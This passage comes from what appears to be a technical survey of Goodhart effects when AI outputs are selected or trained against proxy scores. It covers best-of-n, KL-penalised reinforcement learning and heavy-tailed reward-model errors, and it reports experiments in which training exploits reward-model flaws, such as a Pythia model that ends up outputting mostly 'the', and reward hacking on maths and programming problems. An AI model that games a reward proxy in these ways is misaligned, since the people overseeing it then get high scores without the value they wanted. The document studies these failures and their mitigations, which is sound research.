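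The problem is visible in the labels themselves. The nine unreliable ones have a variance of about 71.5, and the dice alone would produce about 66.5, so almost all of the variation is noise and k is only about 0.07. Pulling the 60 towards the group average of 48.6 gives about 49.4, so the corrected choice is the box that certainly holds 50. The correction changes the decision here because some labels are much noisier than others, whereas with equal noise it changed only the winner's score.

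Recent evidence suggests that such corrections can tolerate some mistakes in their assumptions. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested one in simulations and on real cases at Meta. They report that it reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

The correction also assumes that the candidates come from the same distribution as the ones used to calibrate it, so a corrected score can go wrong when the population changes. A judge with classical errors transfers more easily to new populations. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* notes that an ideal radiation meter with classical errors would suit any study, whatever the distribution of true doses.

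Suppose a developer calibrates a judge on one model's answers and finds, as before, that scores should be multiplied by 0.8. The developer then uses the judge on a new model whose answers have the same average quality but vary much less (σV falls from 1 to 0.1), while the judge's errors stay the same. The best-scoring of 1,000 answers from the new model gets a corrected score of about 1.32 but has a true value of about 0.06. Nearly all of the differences in score are now noise, but multiplying by 0.8 still counts 80% of each difference as real.

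Best-of-n and threshold selection do not cause this problem by themselves, because they choose from the original distribution. In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not cause it either. Its ideal solution multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on the score, so responses with the same score keep their original mix of good and bad. In actual training, however, an update can make some high-scoring responses much more common than others with the same score, and the favoured ones may be worse. The robot hand that learned to hover in front of the ball is an extreme case.

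### How much the effect matters

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four forms and say that it "cannot be avoided". They hold that any inexact metric must diverge from the goal in the tail. This claim is too strong if it refers to average overstatement, because a judge with Berkson errors is inexact but does not overstate value on average. It is closer to true of regret, but an inexact score causes no regret if its errors are too small to change which candidate comes first. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* states the claim more carefully, saying that the effect is unavoidable in unconstrained optimisation of a fixed metric but the resulting mistakes should be avoidable.

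Gao and colleagues give some support to the more pessimistic view. They calculate that repeatedly retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback would not reduce the regressional part of the gap between score and true value. However, they assume that the coefficient for this part stays the same from one round to the next, so their calculation cannot show that better feedback wouldn't reduce the noise.

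Garrabrant thinks the regressional effect is the hardest to avoid and by far the most benign. His advice to take the highest-scoring candidate is sound when all the scores are about equally noisy, but it fails in the examples of the boxes of coins and the judge that has knowledge of only half its subjects.

Even when the candidate with the highest score is the best bet, the overstatement can lead to a bad decision about whether to use it at all. Suppose a company will release a system only if its true value is at least 3. The winner of the best-of-1,000 example scores 3.62, but a system with that score has only about a 41% chance of a true value of 3 or more, so the company should probably not release it.

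*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to calling any of this Goodhart's law, and would reserve the term for failures that go beyond the error one should expect from an imperfect measure. It argues that if taller basketball players are better on average at every height, then height is as good a guide among the tallest players as among the rest, and no statistical regularity has collapsed. The normal model supports this argument, because a candidate's expected value is 0.8 times its score whether the score is 1 or 4, and true values scatter equally widely around that expectation at both scores.

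The critic concedes that people may underestimate how badly a highly correlated measure performs at the top. In the example, the correlation between score and true value is 0.89 across all candidates but only about 0.46 among the top one in a thousand. The correlation drops, even though the underlying relationship is the same, because those candidates have similar scores and noise accounts for more of the differences between them.

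The objection therefore holds for normal noise, but independent noise can sometimes break the relationship between score and true value. With the judge that knows only half of its subjects, true value rises with the score up to a point and then falls. Someone who checked only ordinary scores would find that true value reliably rises with the score, but this pattern would fail once they selected for high scores.

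## What do heavy-tailed errors do to strong selection?

With normally distributed errors, a bigger batch of candidates gave a better winner, even though the winner's score overstated its value. If very large errors are common enough, the winner stops improving as the batch grows and then gets worse.

Suppose true values have a standard normal distribution, and each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error with P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1. These errors average 1.5, but subtracting 1.5 from every score would not change which candidate wins. The largest error is typically about 10 among 1,000 candidates and about 100 among a million, while the largest true values are only about 3.2 and 4.9. The error therefore determines which candidate wins, and the winner's true value is little better than that of a candidate picked at random.

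The table shows what happens if a developer accepts every candidate with a score of at least t.

| Cut-off t | Share accepted | Average true value of those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.28 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.03 |

Keeping roughly the top tenth works best here. A developer who keeps only the top one in a million does barely better than one who ignores the scores and gets an average true value of zero.

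### How fast high scores thin out

When true values are standard normal and independent of the errors, the last column has an exact formula:

E[V | U ≥ t] = f(t) / P(U ≥ t),

where f is the probability density of the score. To see why, fix the error at x. The candidate then passes if V ≥ t − x. For a standard normal variable, the average of V over the passing cases, counting each failure as zero, equals the normal density at t − x. That is also the density of the score at t for a candidate with this error. Averaging over all errors gives f(t), and dividing by the probability of passing gives the formula.

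Statisticians call the right-hand side a hazard rate. It measures how quickly candidates drop out as the cut-off rises. If it is 0.3, raising the cut-off by 0.1 removes about 3% of the accepted candidates.

For errors with the tail x⁻³, the hazard rate at high scores is about 3/t, so it shrinks towards zero as the cut-off t rises, and the average true value shrinks with it. If the errors have an exponential tail, e^(−λx), the hazard rate settles at λ and the average true value levels off. If the errors are normal, both keep growing roughly in proportion to t. In this model, stricter selection keeps raising the average true value only if the probability of high scores falls faster than exponentially.

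### Independent errors in general

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post that analysed this kind of selection, summed up the result as practical advice. With heavy-tailed independent errors one should not optimise too hard, and with light-tailed ones one "can go full speed ahead". Kwa and colleagues give the formal versions. Their negative result needs four assumptions:

- V and X are independent.
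- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that if X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, in the sense that tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero for some p > 1.

Under these assumptions, E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t grows. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart because the score rises without limit while average true value ends up no higher than before optimisation.

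The subexponential condition is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. Roughly, it means that when a sum of independent terms is very large, it is usually because one term is very large. For example, if two strangers have a billion dollars between them, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

The proof depends on how selection changes the mix of true values. With a cut-off of t, a candidate worth v passes only if its error is at least t − v. At a cut-off of 10, a candidate worth 3 needs an error of 7, and a candidate worth 0 needs an error of 10. With the power-law errors, errors above 7 are only 2.9 times as common as errors above 10, and at a cut-off of 100 the ratio falls to 1.1. Candidates worth about 3 start out 90 times rarer than candidates worth about 0, so they are still rare among those that pass. If the errors were instead normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, errors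 above 7 would be more than 10⁴⁴ times as common as errors above 10, and candidates worth about 3 would far outnumber those worth about 0 among those that pass.

Kwa and colleagues prove this by splitting the range of V into four regions, using a function h(t) that grows slowly with t. Between −h(t) and h(t), the error's tail is so flat that selection barely changes the distribution of V. Values below −h(t) are rare, and selection makes them rarer. Values between h(t) and t − h(t) can pass only if the error is also large, and when the error is subexponential, this combination is much less likely than a single huge error. Values above t − h(t) need little error to pass, but V's lighter tail makes them too rare to affect the average.

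That last step holds only if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's. Suppose P(V > v) = v⁻³·⁵ and P(X > x) = x⁻³, so the error has the heavier tail. At a cut-off of 10,000, about 1% of the accepted candidates pass because V itself is above 10,000. Those candidates have an average true value of 14,000, so they add about 140 to the overall average, and this contribution grows with the square root of the cut-off. Stronger selection therefore keeps raising the average true value, even though errors cause most of the high scores. With power-law tails, the assumption of Kwa and colleagues holds only if the two exponents differ by more than 1.

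El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring candidates. They state that, for power laws, this correlation turns negative under strong selection whenever the error has the heavier tail. But a constant in their formula, which they describe as positive, is negative when the exponents differ by less than 1, and the correlation is then positive. The corrected result agrees with the example above.

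Their explanation of how a negative correlation can arise is still useful. With a tail of x⁻³, errors above any level x average 1.5x, so a candidate that needs a bigger error also tends to overshoot by more. At a cut-off of 10, a candidate worth 0 needs an error of at least 10. If accepted, it has an average error of 15 and so an average score of 15. A candidate worth 2 needs an error of at least 8. If accepted, it has an average error of 12 and an average score of 14, which is lower than the worse candidate's.

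El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rule of thumb that selecting a fraction smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation, can be counterproductive. For ρ = 0.9, this means keeping nearly half of the candidates. The rule comes from a case with bounded true values and small power-law errors, and it can be far too cautious elsewhere. In the opening example, ρ is about 0.76, so a developer following the rule would keep 87% of the candidates, but keeping about 10% gave the best result.

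### When independent errors do no lasting harm

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result, again assuming that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean. If V has no upper limit and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows, so that each extra unit of error becomes ever less likely, then E[V | U > t] grows without limit.

The proof compares candidates worth less than c, for any level c, with candidates worth more than c + 1. The worse candidates need an error at least one unit larger to pass. As the cut-off rises, that extra unit becomes so unlikely that the ratio of better to worse candidates among those that pass grows without limit. Their average true value therefore eventually exceeds c, whatever c is. If V has a maximum, the same argument shows that the average approaches it.

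Normal errors meet the condition on the tail, but exponential errors do not, because their ratio stays fixed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when errors are exponential and true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising the cut-off past a certain point has no effect on the true values of the accepted candidates. If the errors average 0.1, for example, the accepted candidates have an average true value of 0.90 at every cut-off above 1. They call this a weak Goodhart effect, since further optimisation is useless but harmless.

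They also tried log-normal errors, where the logarithm of the error is normal. They had no proof, but their computations suggested that true value would rise, fall, and then rise above its first peak. They warned that the numbers might be unreliable. The second rise cannot last, because log-normal errors are subexponential and the true values in this example are bounded. The negative result of Kwa and colleagues therefore applies, and the average true value must return to 0.5.

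Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. They gave true values a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1, so true value accounted for 80% of the variance in scores, as in the earlier best-of-1,000 example. With normal errors, the winner's true value rose steadily with n. With log-normal errors or errors from Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails, it usually began to fall between n = 100 and n = 1,000, though in one of those six combinations the peak came much later. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite, the winner was never much better than a random draw. The overall correlation between score and true value was about 0.89 in every case except the Lévy one, so it could not be used to predict which errors would make the winner's true value fall.

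### A penalty on KL divergence

Kwa and colleagues show that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning does not necessarily prevent training from exploiting rare errors when those errors are heavy-tailed.

If scores have the tail x⁻³, the probability of a score above 1,000 is one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1%, while keeping the relative frequencies on each side of 1,000 the same, raises the mean score by about 15, because scores above 1,000 average 1,500. The KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of a score above a million to one in 100,000 instead, in the same way, also raises the mean by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

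In general, putting probability c/t above t raises the mean by at least about c, and it costs at most about

(c/t) · log(1 / P(X > t)) nats.

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t rises. Since c can be any number, a distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original, as long as the original has a heavy tail and a finite mean.

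If a variable has a light tail, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded increase in its mean, and the possible increase goes to zero as the divergence does. For example, raising the mean of a standard normal variable by 15 requires a KL divergence of at least 15²/2, or about 112 nats.

The main result follows from these two facts. If the score has a heavy tail under the reference model and true value has a light one, some policies have arbitrarily high average scores and a KL divergence close to zero, but their average true value cannot be noticeably above the reference model's. For instance, if true value is standard normal under the reference model, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats can raise its average by at most about 0.024. This argument doesn't assume that the error is independent of true value.

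A language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so Kwa and colleagues also have to show that a model could produce the shifted distribution. They assume that adding a token to a text has a predictable result and that the score depends only on the finished text. They then reweight complete responses by a factor that depends only on the score. The new policy picks each token according to its probability in the reweighted distribution, given the text so far. Since responses with the same score keep their relative frequencies, moving from scores to texts adds nothing to the KL divergence. The assumptions fit a chatbot's answer quite well but fit an agent less well, because an agent's environment may respond unpredictably.

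The resulting policy behaves exactly like the reference model except on rare occasions, when it produces an output with an enormous score. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a plain-language account of these results, originally suggested that nobody could detect this from the policy's behaviour. A commenter objected that such scores would have to appear during training, where anyone could spot them as outliers. The reply accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but suggested that future training methods might use rewards that are harder for people to inspect.

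A second limitation is that training may not find these policies, even though they exist. With a heavy-tailed score, E[U] − β · KL has no maximum, so the theory doesn't determine a single result. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow without limit, in which case true value might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence near a fixed target. Suppose a model can use its limited divergence to produce better answers, more frequent exploits or more extreme ones. Once exploits supply most of the score, the model can raise its average score with the least divergence by making them more extreme and letting ordinary answers get worse.

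Kwa and colleagues tested this kind of training on Pythia 1B, a small language model. They used a reward model's score as the true value and added an artificial heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later its responses consisted largely of that word, and scores passed a billion. The experiment shows only that this failure can happen, because they designed the bonus to cause problems and warn that the outcome depends on training settings.

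*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests limiting how much more likely any single action can become, instead of limiting KL divergence. In the opening example, if no candidate may become more than K times as likely as before, the highest average score comes from keeping the top fraction 1/K. When K is about 10, the average true value is close to 1.28, the best in the table. It falls to about 0.31 when K is 1,000 and to 0.03 when K is a million. Any such limit therefore leaves some benefit in this example, but a developer has to set it low to get much. The paper also suggests capping the score itself.

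For light-tailed errors, the KL penalty can work as intended. Kwa and colleagues state that if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V is unbounded, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. Their printed proof skips some steps, and the statement also needs tails lighter than every exponential, because otherwise no best policy exists once β is small enough. Under that stronger assumption, the result follows because the best policy multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Since V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy shifts V as it would if the score had no errors. For example, if V is standard normal under the reference model, its average becomes 1/β. Errors still make the policy drift further from the reference model, but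 they don't reduce its true value at a given β.

### Errors that depend on true value

Most of the results for selection assume independence, which is hard to defend. A review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls the assumption implausible because people usually worry about Goodhart's law when the proxy behaves differently in different domains. Kwa and colleagues agree that real reward models seem to violate the assumption, and they show with a counterexample that light tails are not enough without independence.

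In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value V is standard normal. The error is normal with a mean of zero and a variance of 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The errors have light tails and average zero at every true value. But an error with a standard deviation of 2 produces very high scores far more often than a true value with a standard deviation of 1, so at high cut-offs nearly every accepted candidate has V between −1 and 1. As the cut-off rises, the average true value of accepted candidates approaches 1, because candidates at the top of that range need the smallest errors to pass. The paper mistakenly gives the limit as 0, but it is right that the average true value stops growing.

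Strong selection gives much worse results if the noisy band is moved to candidates worth between −3 and −2. Suppose only these candidates have errors, with the same variance of 4. They make up about 2% of all candidates, and the correlation between score and true value is 0.96. About one candidate in 700 reaches a cut-off of 3, and those accepted are worth 2.94 on average. About one in 300,000 reaches a cut-off of 5, and those accepted are worth −1.57 on average. As the cut-off rises further, the average approaches −2, far below the average of zero for all candidates.

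When errors are independent of true value, selection cannot lower the average true value, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Selection can lower it only if bad candidates are more likely than good ones to have large errors in their favour.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which the average true value of the selected candidates falls towards minus infinity as the cut-off rises. In this case, true values have no lower limit, and the errors have the same mean and variance at every true value, differing only in that worse candidates have slightly thicker error tails.

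*The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also drops the independence assumption and gives a heavy-tailed example in which true value falls to its minimum. A calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors of a candidate worth v have the tail x⁻⁽³⁺ᵛ⁾, so the tail is x⁻³ for the worst candidates and x⁻⁴ for the best. Without selection, the average true value is 0.5. Among accepted candidates, it is about 0.14 at a cut-off of 1,000 and about 0.07 at a cut-off of a million. It slowly approaches zero as the cut-off rises further.

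Dependence can arise without being contrived. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually change what its user wants. The measure used to choose an algorithm underestimated how strongly past recommendations would affect the user. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a 0.8 correlation. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while another candidate scored 56,539 on the goal. They present this as an illustration of the risk, not as evidence about real recommendation systems.

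### Why jointly normal proxies are safe

Dependence does no such damage if V and X are jointly normal, a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi also work out. Let r be the correlation between V and X, and let both have mean zero. Then

E[V | U = u] = u · (σV² + r·σV·σX) / (σV² + σX² + 2r·σV·σX).

With r = 0, this is the formula from the previous section. The numerator is the covariance of V and U, and the denominator is the variance of U. The fraction is the same at every score, so if the proxy correlates positively with true value among ordinary candidates, a higher score predicts a higher true value however strong the selection is.

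Even a very poor proxy has this property. Suppose σV = 1, σX = 2 and r = −0.4, so that worse candidates tend to have more favourable errors. The correlation between score and true value is only 0.11, but the winner of a million candidates has an average true value of about 0.53, and a larger batch would give a better winner. If r were −0.6, the correlation would be negative from the start, and we would see the problem in an ordinary sample. In the noisy-band example, by contrast, selecting on a proxy with a correlation of 0.96 eventually picked some of the worst candidates. V and the errors within the band were each normal in that example, but V and the errors were not jointly normal.

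Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish strong, weak and benign forms of Goodhart's law from cases in which the law does not apply. *Take Goodhart Seriously* explains that optimisation remains useful under the benign form, becomes useless under the weak form and does harm under the strong form. "Harm" can mean that stricter selection lowers true value from its peak, or that it lowers true value below where it started. In the opening example, true value falls from its peak of about 1.3 but never below its starting level, whereas in the example with the noisy band between −3 and −2, it falls below that level.

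*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI because a proxy leaves many aspects of what people want unconstrained, which probably gives the error a heavier tail than true value. This claim about tails is a guess, and the theorems do not directly support it because they cover only particular families of distributions. Even if the guess is right, a heavier-tailed error alone does not push true value below its starting point.

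It also argues that nobody can find in advance the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm, and that developers therefore need a firm limit on optimisation. The examples support the first claim only in part. Someone who measured only the correlation would miss the noisy band, but comparing scores with true values across the whole range would reveal it, since one ordinary candidate in fifty is in it. Differences between the extreme tails are much harder to find. In the example with tails between x⁻³ and x⁻⁴, errors above 100 occur once in a million among the worst candidates and once in 100 million among the best, so even a check of 100,000 candidates of each kind would probably find no such error.

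## Can a proxy with no exploitable inputs have heavy-tailed errors?

Strong selection on a score with heavy-tailed errors can go wrong even if nobody attacks the judge. Whether a robust judge can make such errors depends on their source. If each answer gets the same error every time, a judge with heavy-tailed errors must enormously overrate some answers, which someone could in principle find and exploit. But if the errors are random, or come from facts unavailable to the judge, they can be heavy-tailed even though no answer is exploitable.

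### Errors fixed by the answer

Suppose the error depends only on the input, so that scoring an answer twice gives the same result. If the error has a heavy upper tail, then for any tolerance ε some answer has a larger error. Uniform robustness requires U − V ≤ ε throughout the domain, so it excludes a heavy upper tail. It does not limit the lower tail, so the judge can still cause regret by badly underrating all the best answers.

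A proxy that is robust to small changes can still have errors with a heavy upper tail, because small changes add up. If a judge adds 0.1 to an essay's score for each word that flatters the reader, and the number of flattering words has a heavy tail among the model's essays, then the error has one too. Even a judge that gives every essay an 8 can have heavy-tailed errors. Its error is 8 − V, where V is the essay's true value, so the error has a heavy upper tail if the harm done by the worst essays has one.

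Best-of-n is a search that queries the judge n times, so search-limited robustness protects it only while n stays within the search budget.

For example, suppose that in the earlier best-of-1,000 case with normal errors, one answer in a million also gets a bonus B, with P(B > x) = (100/x)³ for x ≥ 100. A batch of 1,000 contains such an answer only about one time in a thousand, so the winner's average true value is still about 2.90. A batch of ten million contains about ten such answers. One of them almost always wins, and its average true value is close to zero.

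In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for true values with a limited range. If a defect affects only the top fraction δ of scores, it changes the winner's average true value by at most nδ times that range. They conclude that no finite pool of scored answers can show that selection will keep improving once n exceeds the size of the pool.

Even within the budget, rare failures can dominate the average. The bonus averages 150 and appears in one batch in 1,000, so it adds about 0.15 to the average overstatement of best-of-1,000. If its tail were 100/x instead, the average overstatement would be infinite, even though the bonus would appear no more often.

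### Errors drawn afresh at each scoring

Suppose the earlier judge, which adds a fresh random error to an answer's exact true value at each scoring, has errors with the tail x⁻³ from the previous section, minus their average of 1.5. The judge still overrates no answer on average, so an adversary has no exploitable answer to find. (An adversary who could resubmit one answer many times and keep the best score would still get an inflated score, but this would work with any answer.) This judge is uniformly robust if U(x) means the average score for x, but not if it means every score the judge might give.

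A proxy with no exploitable inputs can still have heavy-tailed errors. Selecting on a single score does as badly here as in the previous section, because the mathematics is the same. If true values are standard normal, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an average true value of only about 0.4, while the best candidate averages about 3.24.

Scoring the winner again would reveal that it was lucky, but finding a better candidate requires rescoring the others too. The obvious method is to average several scores for each candidate, but the benefit is limited because a single enormous error can dominate the average. Ignoring the 1.5 that all scores share, one error in 1,000 is above 10. The average of nine errors is above 10 about once in 50,000 times, but its tail still falls only as x⁻³.

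Medians work much better. The median of nine errors exceeds 10 only if at least five of them do, which has a probability of about one in eight trillion. The median's tail falls as x⁻¹⁵, which is still technically heavy, so selection would fail, but only with enormous batches.

A developer can score every candidate once and rescore only those that score well. Still ignoring the 1.5, the smallest possible error is 1, so every candidate worth 2 or more scores at least 3 and passes a first-round cut-off of 3. About 95 of 1,000 candidates pass. Scoring each of them nine more times takes about 850 evaluations, and the candidate with the highest median is worth about 3.2 on average.

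Medians have their own weakness when the errors are lopsided. Suppose the judge scores a certain kind of answer 1 point too high 90% of the time and 9 points too low the other 10%. The average error is zero, but the median of nine scores is almost always 1 point too high. Using the median would turn random errors into a fixed error that an optimiser can exploit.

Rescoring does not reduce errors that stay the same each time, but other judges may not make the same errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures of the same goal, though they leave this to future work. Combining measures could reduce only the errors that they do not share.

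### Errors from facts the judge cannot see

A judge's errors may also come from facts missing from the record it reads. In that case, the effect of heavy tails depends on whether the judge is calibrated, meaning that candidates with a score of u are worth u on average.

Suppose a judge forecasts the returns on investments. The forecasts have a standard normal distribution, and actual returns differ from them by unpredictable, heavy-tailed amounts that average zero whatever the forecast. The highest of 1,000 forecasts averages 3.24, and so does the return on that investment. The heavy tail does no harm on average because the errors are independent of the score. In the previous section, the errors were independent of the true value, so a very high score usually indicated a large error.

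An uncalibrated judge can fail badly when the same kind of information is missing. Suppose project proposals state their own benefits, true benefits are standard normal, and exaggerations have the tail x⁻³. A judge who takes claims at face value will pick the biggest exaggeration. A calibrated judge would score each claim at the average true benefit of the proposals that make it, which is about 1.4 for a claim of 4, 0.4 for a claim of 10 and 0.04 for a claim of 100.

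With normal errors, calibration shrank the scores but kept their order. Here it changes the order, and the best proposals to choose are those that claim about 4. Choosing them works only while applicants exaggerate as they did before. Once applicants learn which claims are chosen, even those with worthless projects can claim 4.

### Finite inputs and capped scores

A language model can read only texts of limited length, so a judge built on one has a finite number of possible inputs. If true value depends only on the text, the judge's errors have a maximum, so strictly speaking they cannot be heavy-tailed, and the judge is uniformly robust for some ε. But that robustness is useless if ε is a million. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over their range. For example, cutting off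 the x⁻³ tail at a million would affect only one error in 10¹⁸.

Developers can also cap scores deliberately. In the previous section's example, a cap of 3 makes every candidate that would have scored 3 or more tie for first place. Picking one of these at random gives an average true value of 1.28, however large the batch. With a cap of 100, the average in very large batches would be only 0.03, so a cap helps only if it is low enough.

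Squeezing all scores smoothly into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't help best-of-n. It creates no ties, and best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, as Gui and colleagues point out, so the same candidate wins.

Squeezing does help reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because that method depends on the size of the scores. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the ideal policy makes no response more than e² (about 7.4) times as likely as it was under the reference model. At β = 0.1 the limit is about 22,000, a much weaker protection. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but the developer has to bound each score. If only the average were bounded, a few enormous scores could still push the average close to its maximum, and the policy could then reduce the penalty by staying close to the reference model and giving up true value.

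In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead made scores heavy-tailed. They trained a language model on scores from a small reward model after raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserves the order of the scores, but at the 8th power scores of 2 and 3 become 256 and 6,561. Under a KL penalty, ratings from a stronger reward model, which stood in for true value, rose at first and then collapsed. A method that penalized large increases in a response's probability more heavily gave steadier results.

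Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast the winner's score grows under best-of-n, and conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. But a limit on the score does not protect the true value. Gui and colleagues show that when true values are bounded, independent errors with some of the same tails bring the winner's average true value back to that of a random candidate.

A cap has a drawback when true value itself has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose reward should be its profit. Financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. If the agent's reward is bounded, it has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

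Suppose the agent's daily reward is its profit in millions of dollars, clipped to lie between −1 and 1. A strategy that makes $1 million on 99 days out of 100 and loses $200 million on the other day loses about $1 million a day on average, but its average reward is 0.98. The lower limit makes the judge less robust because it causes strategies like this one to be overrated. The upper limit only causes strategies to be underrated, which leads to regret. For example, a strategy that makes $200 million one day in 100 and nothing otherwise earns $2 million a day on average, but its average reward is 0.01, so the agent would reject it in favour of a steady $0.5 million a day.

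The term "heavy-tailed" can also mean something different when scores have a maximum. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses it for scores that are often close to the maximum, which is nearly the opposite of the usual sense of rare, enormous values.

### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They examined scores for 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Starling score 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama 7B-chat.

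The Pythia model's scores on random text looked roughly normally distributed, and so did Starling's on the model-written text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the model-written text because a chat model is a more realistic starting point for training than a random policy.

Random sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored about 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 implied by their figures, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of about 13.35 nats and would raise the average score by only about 0.026. A policy with the same divergence could instead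 produce only the top-scoring one in about 630,000 of Llama's answers, which would raise the average far more. The sequences found were therefore too improbable to cause catastrophic Goodhart, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a stronger search might do better.

These measurements are of scores, but the theorems concern errors. Kwa and colleagues consider light-tailed scores a strong indication of light-tailed errors, unless true value and error are both heavy-tailed and cancel out, which they regard as unusual. Such cancellation may be more common for judges with a fixed scale. The clipped trading reward always lies between −1 and 1, yet its errors are as heavy-tailed as the losses it cuts off. Conversely, a heavy-tailed score can be harmless if it accurately reflects heavy-tailed profits.

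Even light-tailed errors can do harm if they depend on true value, as the noisy-band example showed. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence is the most likely reason true value eventually fell in Gao's experiments. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the models in Gao's experiments may have had heavier-tailed errors. When errors depend on true value, a lighter tail can even be worse. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, true values average 1 and worse candidates tend to have larger errors. With an error tail of x⁻³, the candidates that pass a cut-off of 100 have an average true value of about one millionth. With a tail of x⁻⁴, the average is about a hundred times smaller.

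In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) compared the scores of correct and incorrect answers directly. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher average score, but the scores of incorrect answers varied more.

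Strong selection for high scores can favor incorrect answers even without a heavy tail, if their scores vary more than those of correct answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, one reward model's scores averaged −2.8 for correct answers, with a variance of 0.49, and −4 for incorrect ones, with a variance of 1.4. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, an incorrect answer would be about eleven times as likely as a correct one to score above zero.

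In practice, selection still helped overall. With another of the reward models, accuracy rose from 31.5% for best-of-32 to 34.3% for best-of-8,192. On the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy fell from 19% to 6%, but some of that fall is guaranteed because they defined the class as problems where more samples eventually hurt.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than answers in general. All six involved writing short programs.

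They also tried to predict where limiting n would improve the results. The spread of the top scores predicted this no better than chance, while how often high-scoring answers were correct predicted it very well. An ordinary measure of how well the model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones worked about equally well. The last two measures need answers already marked as correct or incorrect. The tests used only 32 answers per question, so they don't show whether these findings hold for larger batches.

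## Does robustness hold in extreme states?

Extremal effects arise because developers compare a judge's scores with true values in ordinary circumstances, while an optimiser searches for the highest score anywhere. Manheim and Garrabrant divide these effects into two forms, and showing that a judge is robust to each requires different evidence.

The first form is called model insufficiency. The same relationship between an answer's features and its worth holds everywhere, but the judge uses a simplified version of it. Suppose an answer with s worked examples is worth s − 0.02s², because each extra example adds a little less than the one before. If every answer anyone has checked contains at most two examples, a judge that gives one point per example is never wrong by more than 0.08 on those answers. But an answer with 25 examples scores 25 and is worth 12.5, and an answer with 50 examples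 scores 50 and is worth nothing. In principle, very precise measurements of the short answers would have shown that each extra example adds less.

The second form is a change of regime, where the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples, both involving wind. Instruments may read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for, which changes the relationship between measured speed and wind damage from that point on. Wind speed also varies with height differently near the ground than it does above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. An engineer could learn the correct relationship from low towers and still be wrong above that layer, and more measurements from low towers would not reveal the mistake.

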